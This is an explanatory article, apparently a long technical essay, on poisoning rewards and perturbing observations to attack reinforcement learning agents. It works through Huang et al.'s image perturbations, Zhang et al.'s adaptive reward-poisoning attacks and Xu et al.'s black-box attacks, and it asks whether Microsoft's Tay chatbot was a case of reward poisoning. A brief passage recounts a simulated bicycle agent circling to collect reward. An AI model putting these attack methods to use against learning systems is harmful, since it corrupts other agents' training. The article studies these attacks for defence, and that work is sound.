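# Reward manipulation and adaptive adversaries in deep reinforcement learning

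## How reinforcement learning works and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, control robots and steer cars. An attacker who wants to make an agent misbehave can interfere in several places. Some of the earliest attacks on modern systems, in 2017, made tiny changes to the images that a trained agent receives. Other attackers change the rewards from which an agent learns, or watch what the agent does and respond to it. It is unclear from these descriptions alone whether the latter attacks are harder to defend against than doctored images, or harder to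 carry out.

### States, actions and Q-values

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Many tasks consist of episodes, such as single games, and the environment resets after each one.

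Most methods give less weight to rewards that arrive later. They multiply a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) shows the effect on a grid of five cells with a goal at one end. With γ = 0, the agent considers only its next step, while with γ = 0.9 it seeks the shortest path to the goal.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Q-values satisfy Bellman's equation:

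Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

Suppose four rooms, A, B, C and D, stand in a row. In A the agent can either leave, which ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, or walk forward into B. From B it can only walk to C, and from C to D. A coin worth 1 lies on the way from C to D. Walking out of D ends the episode and earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking forward is worth 1 in C, 0.9 in B and 0.81 in A. Since 0.81 is more than 0.5, the best policy in A is to walk forward.

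The agent does not know these numbers at the start. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, it keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward that has just arrived and α, the learning rate, sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate.

An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate could get stuck. If it happened to leave room A on its first try, it would record 0.5 for leaving and, because its estimate for the untried walk was still 0, leave every time after that. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Exploration also matters to an attacker because it determines how often the agent retries an action it has stopped choosing.

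### How one changed reward spreads

Suppose the table starts at zero and α = 1, so that each update replaces the old estimate entirely. On its first walk through the rooms, the agent learns only that the step from C is worth 1. This value then moves back one room per walk, reaching B as 0.9 on the second walk and A as 0.81 on the third.

A false value spreads through the estimates in the same way. If an attacker now halves the coin's reward to 0.5, the estimate for C drops to 0.5 after one more walk. After the second walk, the estimate for B falls to 0.45, and after the third, the estimate for walking forward from A falls to 0.405. Leaving, at 0.5, now looks better, so the agent switches, even though the attacker never changed a reward that the agent receives in A.

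With ε = 0.1 and two actions in A, the agent now walks forward in only one episode in twenty. If the attacker stops, three forward walks with unaltered rewards will correct the table, but this will take about sixty episodes. If training ends before then, the table will remain wrong. An attacker who wants to keep the agent where it is has to alter the reward only on those exploratory walks.

A table is practical only when there are few states. An agent that plays an Atari game from the screen faces more possible images than any table could list, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network with many layers. A deep Q-network, or DQN, takes the image as input and estimates a Q-value for each action. Other deep algorithms adjust the policy directly, with or without the help of value estimates. The network lets the agent apply what it has learned to images it has never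 seen, but each update also shifts the estimates for many states at once, so a single false reward can affect many estimates. A DQN also stores past steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so a single poisoned reward can enter the training more than once. Q-learning with a table is guaranteed to converge under known conditions, but with a neural network it may diverge, as Murphy notes.

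### Changing what a finished agent sees

Researchers on image recognition had found that small, carefully computed changes to a picture, invisible to a person, could make a neural network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried such changes on game-playing agents. They trained agents for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN and with two algorithms that learn a policy directly, TRPO and A3C. After training, they altered the agents' input.

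The attack computes its changes to the image with the fast gradient sign method. The attacker treats the action that the policy favours as the correct one, works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the policy away from that action, and changes every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. This is smaller than one step of the 8-bit scale in which computers usually store images (1/255, or about 0.004), so the attacker must insert the change after the last rounding, inside the agent's own software. Another version changes a few pixels by a lot, and in Pong it drew a false ball below the real one.

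Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker without access to the target's network. This attacker trained a separate agent on the same game, computed the changes on that agent, and applied them to the target. The less this attacker knew, the weaker the attack became, but in most games it still lowered scores markedly, even when the two agents had learned by different algorithms.

This perturbation is one-shot in the sense that the attacker computes each change from the current input alone, without planning for the rest of the game. The attacker can still make many such changes in one game. According to Behzadan and Munir's (2018) review of the field, *The Faults in Our π\*s*, the first attacks perturbed every observation, while later attackers learned to choose which observations to perturb within an episode.

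Such an attack can cost the agent a point or a whole game, but it leaves the policy as it was. Give the same agent a clean image and it takes its usual action. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, make this their reason for turning to training, where the policy itself is open to attack. In their model an attacker stands between the environment and the agent and adds an amount δ to the reward, so that the Q-learning update becomes:

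Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + δ + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The δ goes into the table and stays there until later experience corrects it. An agent that has stopped learning doesn't use rewards, so this attack works only on agents that are still learning, whether in training or in use. Zhang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that takes its reward from the mood of its users' replies. A malicious user could teach it that compliments are bad by feigning anger when it gives one, without any access to the software.

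The two attacks also exploit different weaknesses. Perturbed images work because neural networks are oversensitive to certain small changes in their input. According to Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward tampering works because a learner under attack may sample the environment too little and mistake an inferior policy for the best one. The four rooms example supports this explanation, since its agent has no neural network. Hardening a network against perturbed images therefore does not by itself make it safer against tampered rewards.

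Researchers usually call attacks of this kind "reward poisoning." The poisoned rewards are intermediate rewards, which an agent receives at individual steps.

### Describing an attack

Attacks differ so much that calling an agent robust means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model describes the assumed attacker, and six features cover most of what matters: when the attack happens, which channel it uses, what the attacker knows, whether the attacker adapts, what the attacker wants, and how much the attacker is allowed to alter.

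An attack takes place during either training or deployment, and its channel is one of the links between agent and environment. Behzadan and Munir illustrate the channels with a self-driving car. A laser can blind its cameras (the observation). False GPS signals can corrupt a reward that depends on the distance to the destination. Someone who controls the actuators can override the agent's choice (the action), and someone who moves obstacles on the road changes the environment itself, including which state follows which (the transition). An intruder can also rewrite the replay memory. Time and channel vary independently, so an attacker can also perturb observations during training, which changes the policy. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, found that most of the attacks studied go through the state or its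 observation and relatively few through rewards or actions.

A white-box attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues' white-box attacker can also read the agent's Q-table at every step, and the only thing it doesn't know in advance is how chance events will turn out. A black-box attacker knows neither the environment nor the algorithm, but authors use the term loosely. Huang and colleagues' black-box attacker can practise on the game itself. Xu and colleagues' is much more limited. It sees each state, action and reward as it occurs, but has too little memory or computing power to learn from them.

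Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks. In a non-adaptive attack, δ is a fixed function of the current state, the action and the next state. Halving the coin is non-adaptive because the attacker does it on every walk, whatever the agent has learned. An adaptive attacker also uses what the agent has learned so far, for instance its Q-table, to choose δ. The term "adaptive" can also describe an adversary who faces a trained agent and bases each move on the agent's past behaviour.

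Some attackers have a target policy, a particular behaviour they want the agent to learn. This policy can specify actions for only a few states. An untargeted attacker only wants the agent to do badly. One measure of an untargeted attack's success is regret, the reward the agent loses by not taking the best action at every step. Xu and colleagues instead judge their attack by how poorly the best policy found in training performs under the true rewards.

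The attacker's budget is the hardest thing to compare across papers. Xu and colleagues use two limits, B for the largest change at any single step and C for the number of steps changed. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, instead use C for the total absolute size of all the changes. Below, C always means the number of changed steps. Zhang and colleagues write Δ for the per-step limit and use "attack cost" to mean the number of rounds in which the agent has not yet adopted the target policy.

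The limits trade off against one another. To turn the agent round in room A, the attacker who halves the coin needs B = 0.5 and C = 3, for a total of 1.5. Subtracting 0.32 from the reward for stepping from room A to room B would immediately lower the value of walking forward from 0.81 to 0.49, with B = 0.32, C = 1 and a total of 0.32. Changing a reward close to the decision requires a smaller total because discounting does not weaken the effect. Smaller changes also give a statistical test for tampering less evidence.

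| Feature | The attack of Huang and colleagues | The halved coin |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Deployment | Training |
| Channel | Observation | Reward |
| Knowledge | The policy network, or a substitute trained on the same game | Enough of the task to know that halving suffices |
| Adaptive? | No; computed afresh from each input | No; the same change on every walk |
| Goal | Low score (untargeted) | Leave from A (target policy) |
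| Budget | As little as 0.001 per pixel, on every input | B = 0.5, C = 3, total cost 1.5 |

### Reward changes that do no harm

Designers also change rewards. When the real reward is rare, they often add smaller ones to guide the agent, a practice known as reward shaping. This can go wrong without any attacker. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 case in which researchers taught an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each lap that took it towards the goal.

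Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Assign each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, a, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward for moving to a state of higher potential and loses it on returning, so it gains nothing by going in circles. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation gives Bellman's equation for the altered rewards, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). The value of every action in a given state therefore falls by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

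These changes can be large without altering which choice is better. In the four rooms, if A has a potential of 1, B has a potential of 10, and everything else, including the end of the episode, has a potential of 0, the reward for stepping from A to B rises from 0 to 8, the reward for stepping from B to C falls from 0 to −10, and the reward for leaving from A falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Walking forward from A is then worth 8 + 0.9 × (−10 + 0.9) = −0.19, against −0.5 for leaving. Walking forward is still better by 0.31, the same margin as before. Halving the coin reversed the choice, even though that change was one-twentieth the size of the largest change here.

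A large change to the rewards is not necessarily dangerous. To have a lasting effect, an attacker has to change which action looks best. Potential-based changes can still affect how fast an agent learns. Murphy reports that, for tabular learners, adding them is equivalent to starting the agent with Φ as its initial guess at the value of each state. A good guess speeds up learning, while a malicious one would slow it down until the agent corrected it, which it eventually would if it kept exploring.

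Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, potential-based changes are the only ones that are safe in every environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other change may leave the agent with an inferior policy, unless one knows more about the task. Such a change does not always alter the agent's choice. For example, taking 0.3 off the coin is not a potential-based change, but walking forward from A is still worth 0.567, more than the 0.5 for leaving. The choice flips only when the attacker takes off more than about 0.38.

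## Changing rewards in response to what a Q-learner has learned

The attacker who halves the coin in the four rooms doesn't use the agent's Q-table. An attacker who could read it would know how far each estimate must move before the agent switches to another action, and could choose each reward change accordingly. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure how much this knowledge helps. Their attacker may add a δ between −Δ and Δ to every reward while the agent is learning, and tries to make the agent follow a target policy for as many rounds as possible.

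They worked out how large Δ has to be for this to succeed and how long different attacks take. Their limits on Δ are solid, but their main result, that adaptive attacks are exponentially faster than non-adaptive ones, holds under narrower conditions than its wording suggests.

### How far a limited attacker can move the Q-values

If no reward changes by more than Δ, the agent's estimates eventually stay within a fixed distance of the true Q-values, Q*:

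Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

This distance is the value of an extra Δ at every step forever, since Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, it is ten times Δ.

The proof compares the attacked agent with two imaginary learners that take exactly the same steps. One always receives the true reward plus Δ and the other the true reward minus Δ. All three start from the same table. The attacked agent's reward always lies between those of the other two, and a higher estimate for the next state can only raise the estimate for the current one, so after every update its table still lies between theirs. The attacker may vary δ erratically, in which case the attacked table need not settle down at all. The imaginary learners, however, face an ordinary task with slightly different rewards, so the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to them, and their tables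 settle at the two ends of the range. That theorem assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks over time, neither too fast nor too slowly. (Formally, the rates must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number.)

Suppose now that the best action in some state beats another by a gap g. At most, the attacker can lower the estimate for the best action by Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the other by the same amount, so the order is safe as long as 2Δ/(1 − γ) is smaller than g. Applied to the closest contest anywhere in the task, this gives the first threshold:

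Δ1 = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state

Below Δ1, the agent learns the optimal policy whatever the attacker does. The threshold Δ2 depends on the target policy and has the same form as Δ1, but it replaces the smallest gap with the largest gap the attacker has to overcome, measured between the best action overall and the best action the target policy allows. Below Δ2, the agent will eventually depart from the target policy in at least one state, although the attacker may still keep it from settling on the optimal policy.

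Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a row of five states, with the goal at the right end. In each of the other four states, the agent can move left or right. Every move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1 and ends the episode. Moving left from the leftmost state hits a wall and leaves the agent in place. With γ = 0.9, the state next to the goal is worth −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. Each state further out is worth −0.1 plus 0.9 times the value of its right-hand neighbour.

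| Steps from the goal | Value of moving right | Value of moving left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.539 | 0.361 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.385 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.247 | 0.292 |
| 4 (at the wall) | 0.385 | 0.247 | 0.1385 |

The gap is smallest at the wall because hitting it delays the agent by one step, while moving left anywhere else delays it by two. The attacker wants the agent to move right everywhere except at the far end, where it should keep hitting the wall. This target policy differs from the optimal policy only in the state with the smallest gap, so Δ1 and Δ2 both equal 0.1 × 0.1385 / 2 = 0.0069. An attacker who can only change each reward by less than this amount, about 7% of the penalty for one move, cannot enforce the target policy.

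Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula for Δ1 also suggests a defence, which is to design the rewards so that the best action is better than the others by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen all the gaps between actions, but it would help only against an attacker whose Δ stayed the same.

### An attack fixed in advance

The simplest way to enforce a target policy is to invent a false reward function and present it consistently. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) analyses this kind of attack on a learner that minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. The attacker reports the same false cost every time the agent takes a given action in a given state. Huang and Zhu call such attacks "stealthy" and regard them as hard to detect, since the agent never sees conflicting costs. Consistency also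 makes the outcome predictable, because Q-learning converges to the solution of the task that the false costs define.

Huang and Zhu proved that the resulting Q-values differ from the true ones by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the size of the falsification. From this they derived a "robust region" around the true costs, inside which no false costs can produce the target policy. For the five-state chain, if size means the largest single change, the region has a radius of 0.0069, the same as Δ2. Zhang and colleagues showed that the limit still holds when the attacker varies the changes from one step to the next.

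Huang and Zhu also gave an exact condition for success. The attack works if and only if, in every state, deviating from the target policy for one action and then returning to it has a higher long-run cost, under the false costs, than following the policy throughout. An attacker who knows the task can use standard optimisation software to find the smallest falsification that meets this condition. On the chain, the attacker's best option is to add Δ to the reward for hitting the wall and subtract Δ from the reward for every step towards the goal. Hitting the wall forever is then worth −1 + 10Δ, and walking to the goal is worth 0.385 − 3.44Δ. The two are equal at Δ ≈ 0.103, so no smaller fixed attack can make the agent stay at the wall permanently.

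Zhang and colleagues compute their non-adaptive attack with a formula instead of a search. The attacker starts from the true Q-values, raises those of the wanted actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers those of the unwanted actions by the same amount. The attacker then uses Bellman's equation to compute the rewards for which these altered Q-values would be correct. The attack is the difference between those rewards and the real ones.

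The divisor 1 + γ keeps every change within the limit. A reward equals the Q-value of an action minus γ times the value of the next state, so if one rises by d and the other falls by d, the reward has to change by (1 + γ)d. To reverse a gap g, the raised and lowered values together must move by more than g, which means that 2Δ/(1 + γ) must exceed g. This gives the third threshold:

Δ3 = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest gap the attacker has to overcome

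For the chain, Δ3 is 0.95 × 0.1385 = 0.132. When Δ is above this value, the formula's attack always succeeds eventually, though the lower figure of 0.103 shows that a better-designed fixed attack can succeed with a smaller Δ. At Δ = 0.2, the agent receives a reward of 0.035 instead of −0.1 for hitting the wall, and −0.3 instead of −0.1 for stepping away from it. Hitting the wall is then worth 0.352 and stepping away 0.280.

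### Steering the agent to one state at a time

These false rewards make the wall attractive to an agent next to it, but the agent is rarely there. Each episode begins in the state beside the goal. With ε = 0.1, an agent whose greedy action is to move right moves left in only one step in twenty. On average, it needs 20 steps to get from the first state to the second. Getting from the second to the third takes another 400, because it usually moves back to the right first, and getting from the third to the wall takes another 7,620. Reaching the wall once therefore takes an average of 8,040 steps, and one more state in the chain would add about 145,000.

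Seeing the Q-table does not solve this problem by itself. An attacker who rewarded the agent only for following the target policy would teach it to move right, away from the wall. The Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues gets around this by first teaching the agent to do things the attacker does not ultimately want.

The attacker's basic method is to correct the reward after each step. It first calculates what the agent's new estimate would be without interference. If the agent has just taken a wanted action, the attacker adds enough reward to put this action ahead of all unwanted ones by a small margin. If the agent has taken an unwanted action, the attacker subtracts enough to put it behind the wanted ones. If the order is already right, the attacker leaves the reward alone. Only a fraction α of any change in reward reaches the estimate, so the attacker divides the required shift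 by α. With only two actions, one visit to a state is enough to set the agent's preference there.

The "wanted" actions change during the attack. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start and works on one at a time, farthest first. Each target state has its own temporary policy, under which the agent should take the target action in that state and in those already taught, and take the quickest route to that state from everywhere else. The attacker corrects the rewards towards this policy until the agent has adopted the target action in that target state, then moves on to the next. After the last one, the attacker keeps correcting the rewards whenever an update would undo the result.

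On the chain, the attacker first teaches the agent what to do at the wall. Suppose that the table starts at zero, α is 0.9, and the agent's first move takes it into the goal. Without the attack, the estimate for this move would rise to 0.81. The attacker wants the agent to go left, so it subtracts slightly more than 0.9 from the reward, which pushes the estimate just below zero. In the next episode the agent goes left, and the attacker cancels the penalty for moving so that going left still looks better. It repeats this along the chain until the agent reaches the wall, where it makes hitting the wall the preferred action. It then teaches the agent to move right in the remaining states, working back towards the goal. The order matters because teaching the agent to move right in the state beside the wall first would have blocked its way to the wall.

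The attack works as designed only if Δ is large enough that the limit never reduces a correction. The threshold for this, Δ4, has no formula, but in simulations of the chain it was 1, which is consistent with the correction of just over 0.9 in the example. A change of 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal and ten times the penalty for a move.

| Threshold | Value on the chain | Meaning |
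|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | 0.0069 | Below it, the agent learns the optimal policy despite any attack |
| Δ2 | 0.0069 | Below it, no attack can hold the target policy in place |
| Δ3 | 0.132 | Above it, the formula's non-adaptive attack succeeds in the long run |
| Δ4 | 1 (simulated) | Above it, the limit never restricts the Fast Adaptive Attack |

### Using reinforcement learning to design the attack

Neither of these hand-made attacks is necessarily the best one, so Zhang and colleagues modelled the attack as an MDP in which the attacker is the agent. The attacker's state consists of the victim's Q-table and its latest step and reward, and the attacker's action is the choice of δ. They used a graded penalty because an all-or-nothing one, such as one point for every round in which the victim does not prefer the target policy, is hard to optimise. For each target state, the penalty measures how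 far the best unwanted action is ahead of the best wanted one, and it falls to zero once the wanted action leads by a set margin.

To solve this problem, they used TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. They trained the attacker against a victim for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or five million steps in total. A real attacker could do this in advance only with a good simulation of both the task and the learner.

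Even with this much practice, TD3 alone never got the victim to adopt all the target actions in any of four tests on chains and a 10 × 10 grid. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its random variations of δ rarely led the victim to the remote target states, so the attacker could not learn what to do there. TD3 did much better when it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned only what to add to it. On the grid, with the harder of two target policies, the combination needed about 500 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the Fast Adaptive Attack alone.

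The same approach extends to deep learners if the attacker's state contains the network's weights and the replay memory instead of the Q-table. Zhang and colleagues tried it on a DQN that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart and was still training. They used an untargeted attack and froze all but the last layer of the network to keep the attacker's state small. The agent's performance collapsed much faster than under a naive attack that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. The test was small, and the naive attack was a weak baseline. Few attackers could read a network's weights at every step, but later attacks on deep learners need no access to the learner.

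### What the attacks cost

Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times on the five-state chain, for 100,000 steps at a time. The average attack costs, in steps without the target policy, were:

| Attack | Δ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, from the formula | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack improved by TD3 | 1 | 13 |

The non-adaptive attack takes close to the 8,040 steps that the agent needs to reach the wall for the first time, so most of that time is probably spent waiting.

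The contrast between 9,430 and 30.4 overstates the benefit of adaptivity, because the adaptive attacker could make changes five times as large. Zhang and colleagues also let TD3 search for the best non-adaptive attack at each Δ, which allows a fairer comparison. A larger Δ improved the non-adaptive attacks only slightly, so the adaptive attacks were much better at Δ = 1, although they were no better at Δ = 0.1. Adaptivity probably did not help at the smaller Δ because an attacker can steer the agent only by overturning its preferences quickly, and small changes take many visits to do that. The advantage must appear somewhere between these two values, in a range that the theory does not cover.

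Zhang and colleagues counted every attack as feasible even at Δ = 0.1, because its cost stayed well below 100,000. But 0.1 is just under 0.103, the minimum Δ for non-adaptive attacks. Under a non-adaptive attack at Δ = 0.1, hitting the wall forever is worth at most 0, while walking to the goal is worth at least 0.041. An agent that kept exploring would therefore eventually leave the wall, however well the attack did over a finite run.

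The measure also doesn't count how much reward the attacker alters in total. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later used that total to separate environments that can be poisoned with small changes from those that need larger ones. Even when an attack succeeds after 13 steps, the attacker has to keep it in place or the agent will recover, as it would in the four rooms.

### How general the speed advantage is

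Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that adaptive attacks can succeed in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, "whereas non-adaptive attacks require exponential steps". Neither the paper nor its appendix proves the lower bound needed to support this, which would show that no non-adaptive attack can be faster. Theorem 4 gives only an upper bound, and only for the attack from the formula. The number of steps that attack needs is at most proportional to L⁵, where L is roughly the time the agent needs to try every action in every state. L can grow exponentially with the number of states, and they argue in the appendix that it does so on the chain, but the attack could still be faster than the upper bound. The fifth power itself comes from a learning rate they chose to simplify the proof.

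The evidence that non-adaptive attacks are slow is therefore experimental. On chains of 3 to 12 states with Δ = 2, the cost of the best non-adaptive attack that TD3 found grew roughly exponentially, while the cost of the Fast Adaptive Attack grew linearly. But TD3 also failed to find good adaptive attacks until it had one to start from, so its poor results with non-adaptive attacks may be due as much to a weak search as to the attacks themselves.

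A fixed change can speed up exploration. Suppose the attacker on the five-state chain subtracts 1.9 from the reward for reaching the goal and 0.19 from the reward for every other move. These changes fit within Δ = 2. They are also potential-based, with a potential of 1.9 everywhere except at the goal, so they do not affect which action is best, and the attacker can combine them with a small bonus for hitting the wall. Every reward is now negative, so an agent whose table starts at zero will rate any action it has not tried above those it has. With α = 0.9, it reaches the wall within about ten steps, barring random moves. A fixed attack therefore does not always need 8,040 steps to produce the first visit, though this doesn't prove that it can establish the whole target policy quickly. Longer chains would also need larger changes, because discounting reduces the influence of distant, untried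 actions.

The polynomial result for adaptive attacks has conditions of its own. For k target states, |S| states, |A| actions and episodes of at most H steps, the cost of the Fast Adaptive Attack is at most

k · |S| · |A| · H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)ᵏ · D

Here D is the average time an exploring agent needs to travel by the best route between the two states that are hardest to connect. Because k is an exponent, each additional target state multiplies the last term by 20 when there are two actions and ε = 0.1. The bound is polynomial only if the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. On the chains, the target policy covers every state, so the theorem doesn't account for the linear growth in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues take that growth as a sign that the bound could be tighter.

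The travel time D is at most proportional to |S|² in grid worlds, the case for which they state the polynomial result, but it can be exponential in other environments. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by most of the same team, shows how bad the worst case can be. It studies teaching, which is mathematically the same problem but with a helpful aim. The teacher has all the powers of the adaptive attacker without the limit Δ, so it sees the Q-table and can set any reward, but it cannot control where the agent's actions lead.

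Their worst case is an environment shaped like a peacock, with a long neck of states that leads to a fan of tail states. In each neck state, only one action leads onward, and it works only with probability p. If the agent takes another action or the right one fails, it is stranded until the episode ends. To teach the agent what to do in a tail state, the attacker has to get it through the whole neck, which takes an average of (1/(p(1 − ε)))ⁿ attempts for a neck of n states. With p = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and ten neck states, that is about 2,900 attempts per visit. No choice of rewards can reduce this number, since rewards affect only where the agent tries to go, so even the best adaptive attack can take time exponential in the length of the neck.

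The theorems behind Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3 assume a learning rate that shrinks over time, while the experiments use a constant 0.9. This probably does little harm to the thresholds on the chain, where moves and rewards are deterministic and a shrinking rate would have no noise to average out. But the high rate helps the adaptive attacker a great deal. A single update at α = 0.9 replaces nine-tenths of the old estimate, whereas shifting an estimate by 0.1385 in one step at α = 0.01 would require changing the reward by almost 14. The theorem on the Fast Adaptive Attack assumes that Δ is always large enough, but any given Δ may turn out to be too small if the rate keeps falling and the agent first reaches a target state late in training.

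Adaptive attacks can do more harm than non-adaptive ones even when the agent has no states to move between. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes tests on bandit problems, which have no such states and in which the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions. A learner trained against non-adaptive poisoning had a regret of about 14 against non-adaptive attackers and about 45 against adaptive ones. Part of this difference may arise because the learner had not trained against adaptive attackers.

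### Whether Tay was a case of reward poisoning

As a real-world example of the danger, Zhang and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users goaded it into posting racist and misogynistic remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after sixteen hours. This would count as reward poisoning only if Tay learned from rewards that its users could falsify, and nothing in the available accounts indicates that it did.

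Zhang and colleagues cite Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), a study of how Twitter users reacted to Tay. Neff and Nagy say they do not aim to explain Tay's inner workings, but they report that it could store and search past conversations and use them to rank possible replies. They also mention a press report that users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan had shared a way to make Tay repeat offensive statements. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says that "a coordinated attack" exploited a vulnerability, but does not describe the vulnerability. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, Tay learned mainly by analysing the tweets it received and incorporating their language.

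The best argument on the other side comes from XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot whose technology Microsoft used for Tay. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes conversation as a Markov decision process in which the reward is the user's engagement, measured by the length of the conversation. A malicious user could in principle falsify such a reward, but in practice XiaoIce took most of its replies from a database of earlier conversations. Others came from a neural network trained to imitate those conversations, and hand-written rules governed many of its other skills. Engagement influenced the system mainly through A/B tests, in which the engineers compared versions and kept the better one. The paper describes XiaoIce two years after Tay, however, and the two systems may have differed.

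This evidence suggests that Tay's users corrupted the text it drew its replies from, and sometimes had it repeat their words. Tay is therefore better evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a system that learns from them in public than that they can corrupt one through its rewards.

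## Poisoning deep reinforcement learning without knowing the algorithm

Zhang and colleagues' non-adaptive attack requires the true Q-values, and their adaptive attack requires access to the agent's Q-table after every step. An outsider who tampers with the feedback to another company's robot or recommendation system would usually have neither. Xu and colleagues asked how much damage such an outsider could do to a deep reinforcement learning agent. Their attacker knows which states and actions are possible and can change each reward before the agent receives it, but does not know the rules of the task or the learning algorithm.

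This attacker cannot predict what the agent will do next, let alone calculate the best change to each reward. Xu and colleagues get around this by assuming only that the agent is good at learning.

### Training the agent on a false task

The attacker chooses a second reward function and, at every step, replaces the true reward with this function's reward for the same state and action. Xu and colleagues call this an adversarial MDP attack because the agent in effect trains in a different MDP with the same states, actions and transitions. The second reward function stays fixed, so the attack is non-adaptive, and an agent that can learn ordinary tasks should learn this one too.

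The assumption has two parts. After T steps of training, with a probability of at least 1 − p, the agent has found a nearly optimal policy, and it has taken something other than the optimal action on no more than a small fraction q of the steps. (For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, q is the average distance from the optimal action, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

The second part keeps the attack cheap. Suppose the false rewards differ from the true ones only for actions that are bad in the false task. A competent agent soon stops taking those actions except to explore, which leaves the attacker with little to change. With discrete actions, the expected number of changed steps is at most

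C = [(1 − p) · q + p] · T

The last p covers the runs in which the agent fails to learn and the attacker may have to change every reward. With q = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the limit is about 6% of all steps.

In the four-room example, an attacker who subtracts 0.32 from the reward for stepping from A to B has to act only in the one episode in twenty when the agent still walks forward. Adding 0.32 to the reward for leaving would create the same preference, but the attacker would have to keep adding it in the other nineteen episodes.

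Reversing the sign of rewards is a weak attack when the attacker can change only a few steps. It makes the best policy in the false task the worst in the real one, but only if the attacker changes almost every step. When Xu and colleagues allowed changes to only 1% of steps, an agent learning to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the algorithm TD3 still scored 3,157, compared with 3,502 without an attack. Other researchers had used sign reversal to test a learner built to withstand corrupted data, but a learner can pass such a weak test and still be vulnerable.

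### Random changes, forbidden actions and prescribed actions

As a baseline, Xu and colleagues use an attacker who adds the same amount to the reward at randomly chosen steps, whatever the agent does. On average, this shifts the reward for every action equally, so its effect on a policy depends only on how long the episodes last. If all episodes have the same length, the ranking of policies stays the same. If good policies also last longer, as when balancing a pole, random bonuses increase their advantage.

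Their two main attacks start from a randomly generated policy π†, which assigns an action to every state. In the action evasion attack, the attacker penalises the assigned action:

δ = −Δ if a = π†(s), and 0 otherwise

In the action inducing attack, the attacker penalises all the others:

δ = −Δ if a ≠ π†(s), and 0 otherwise

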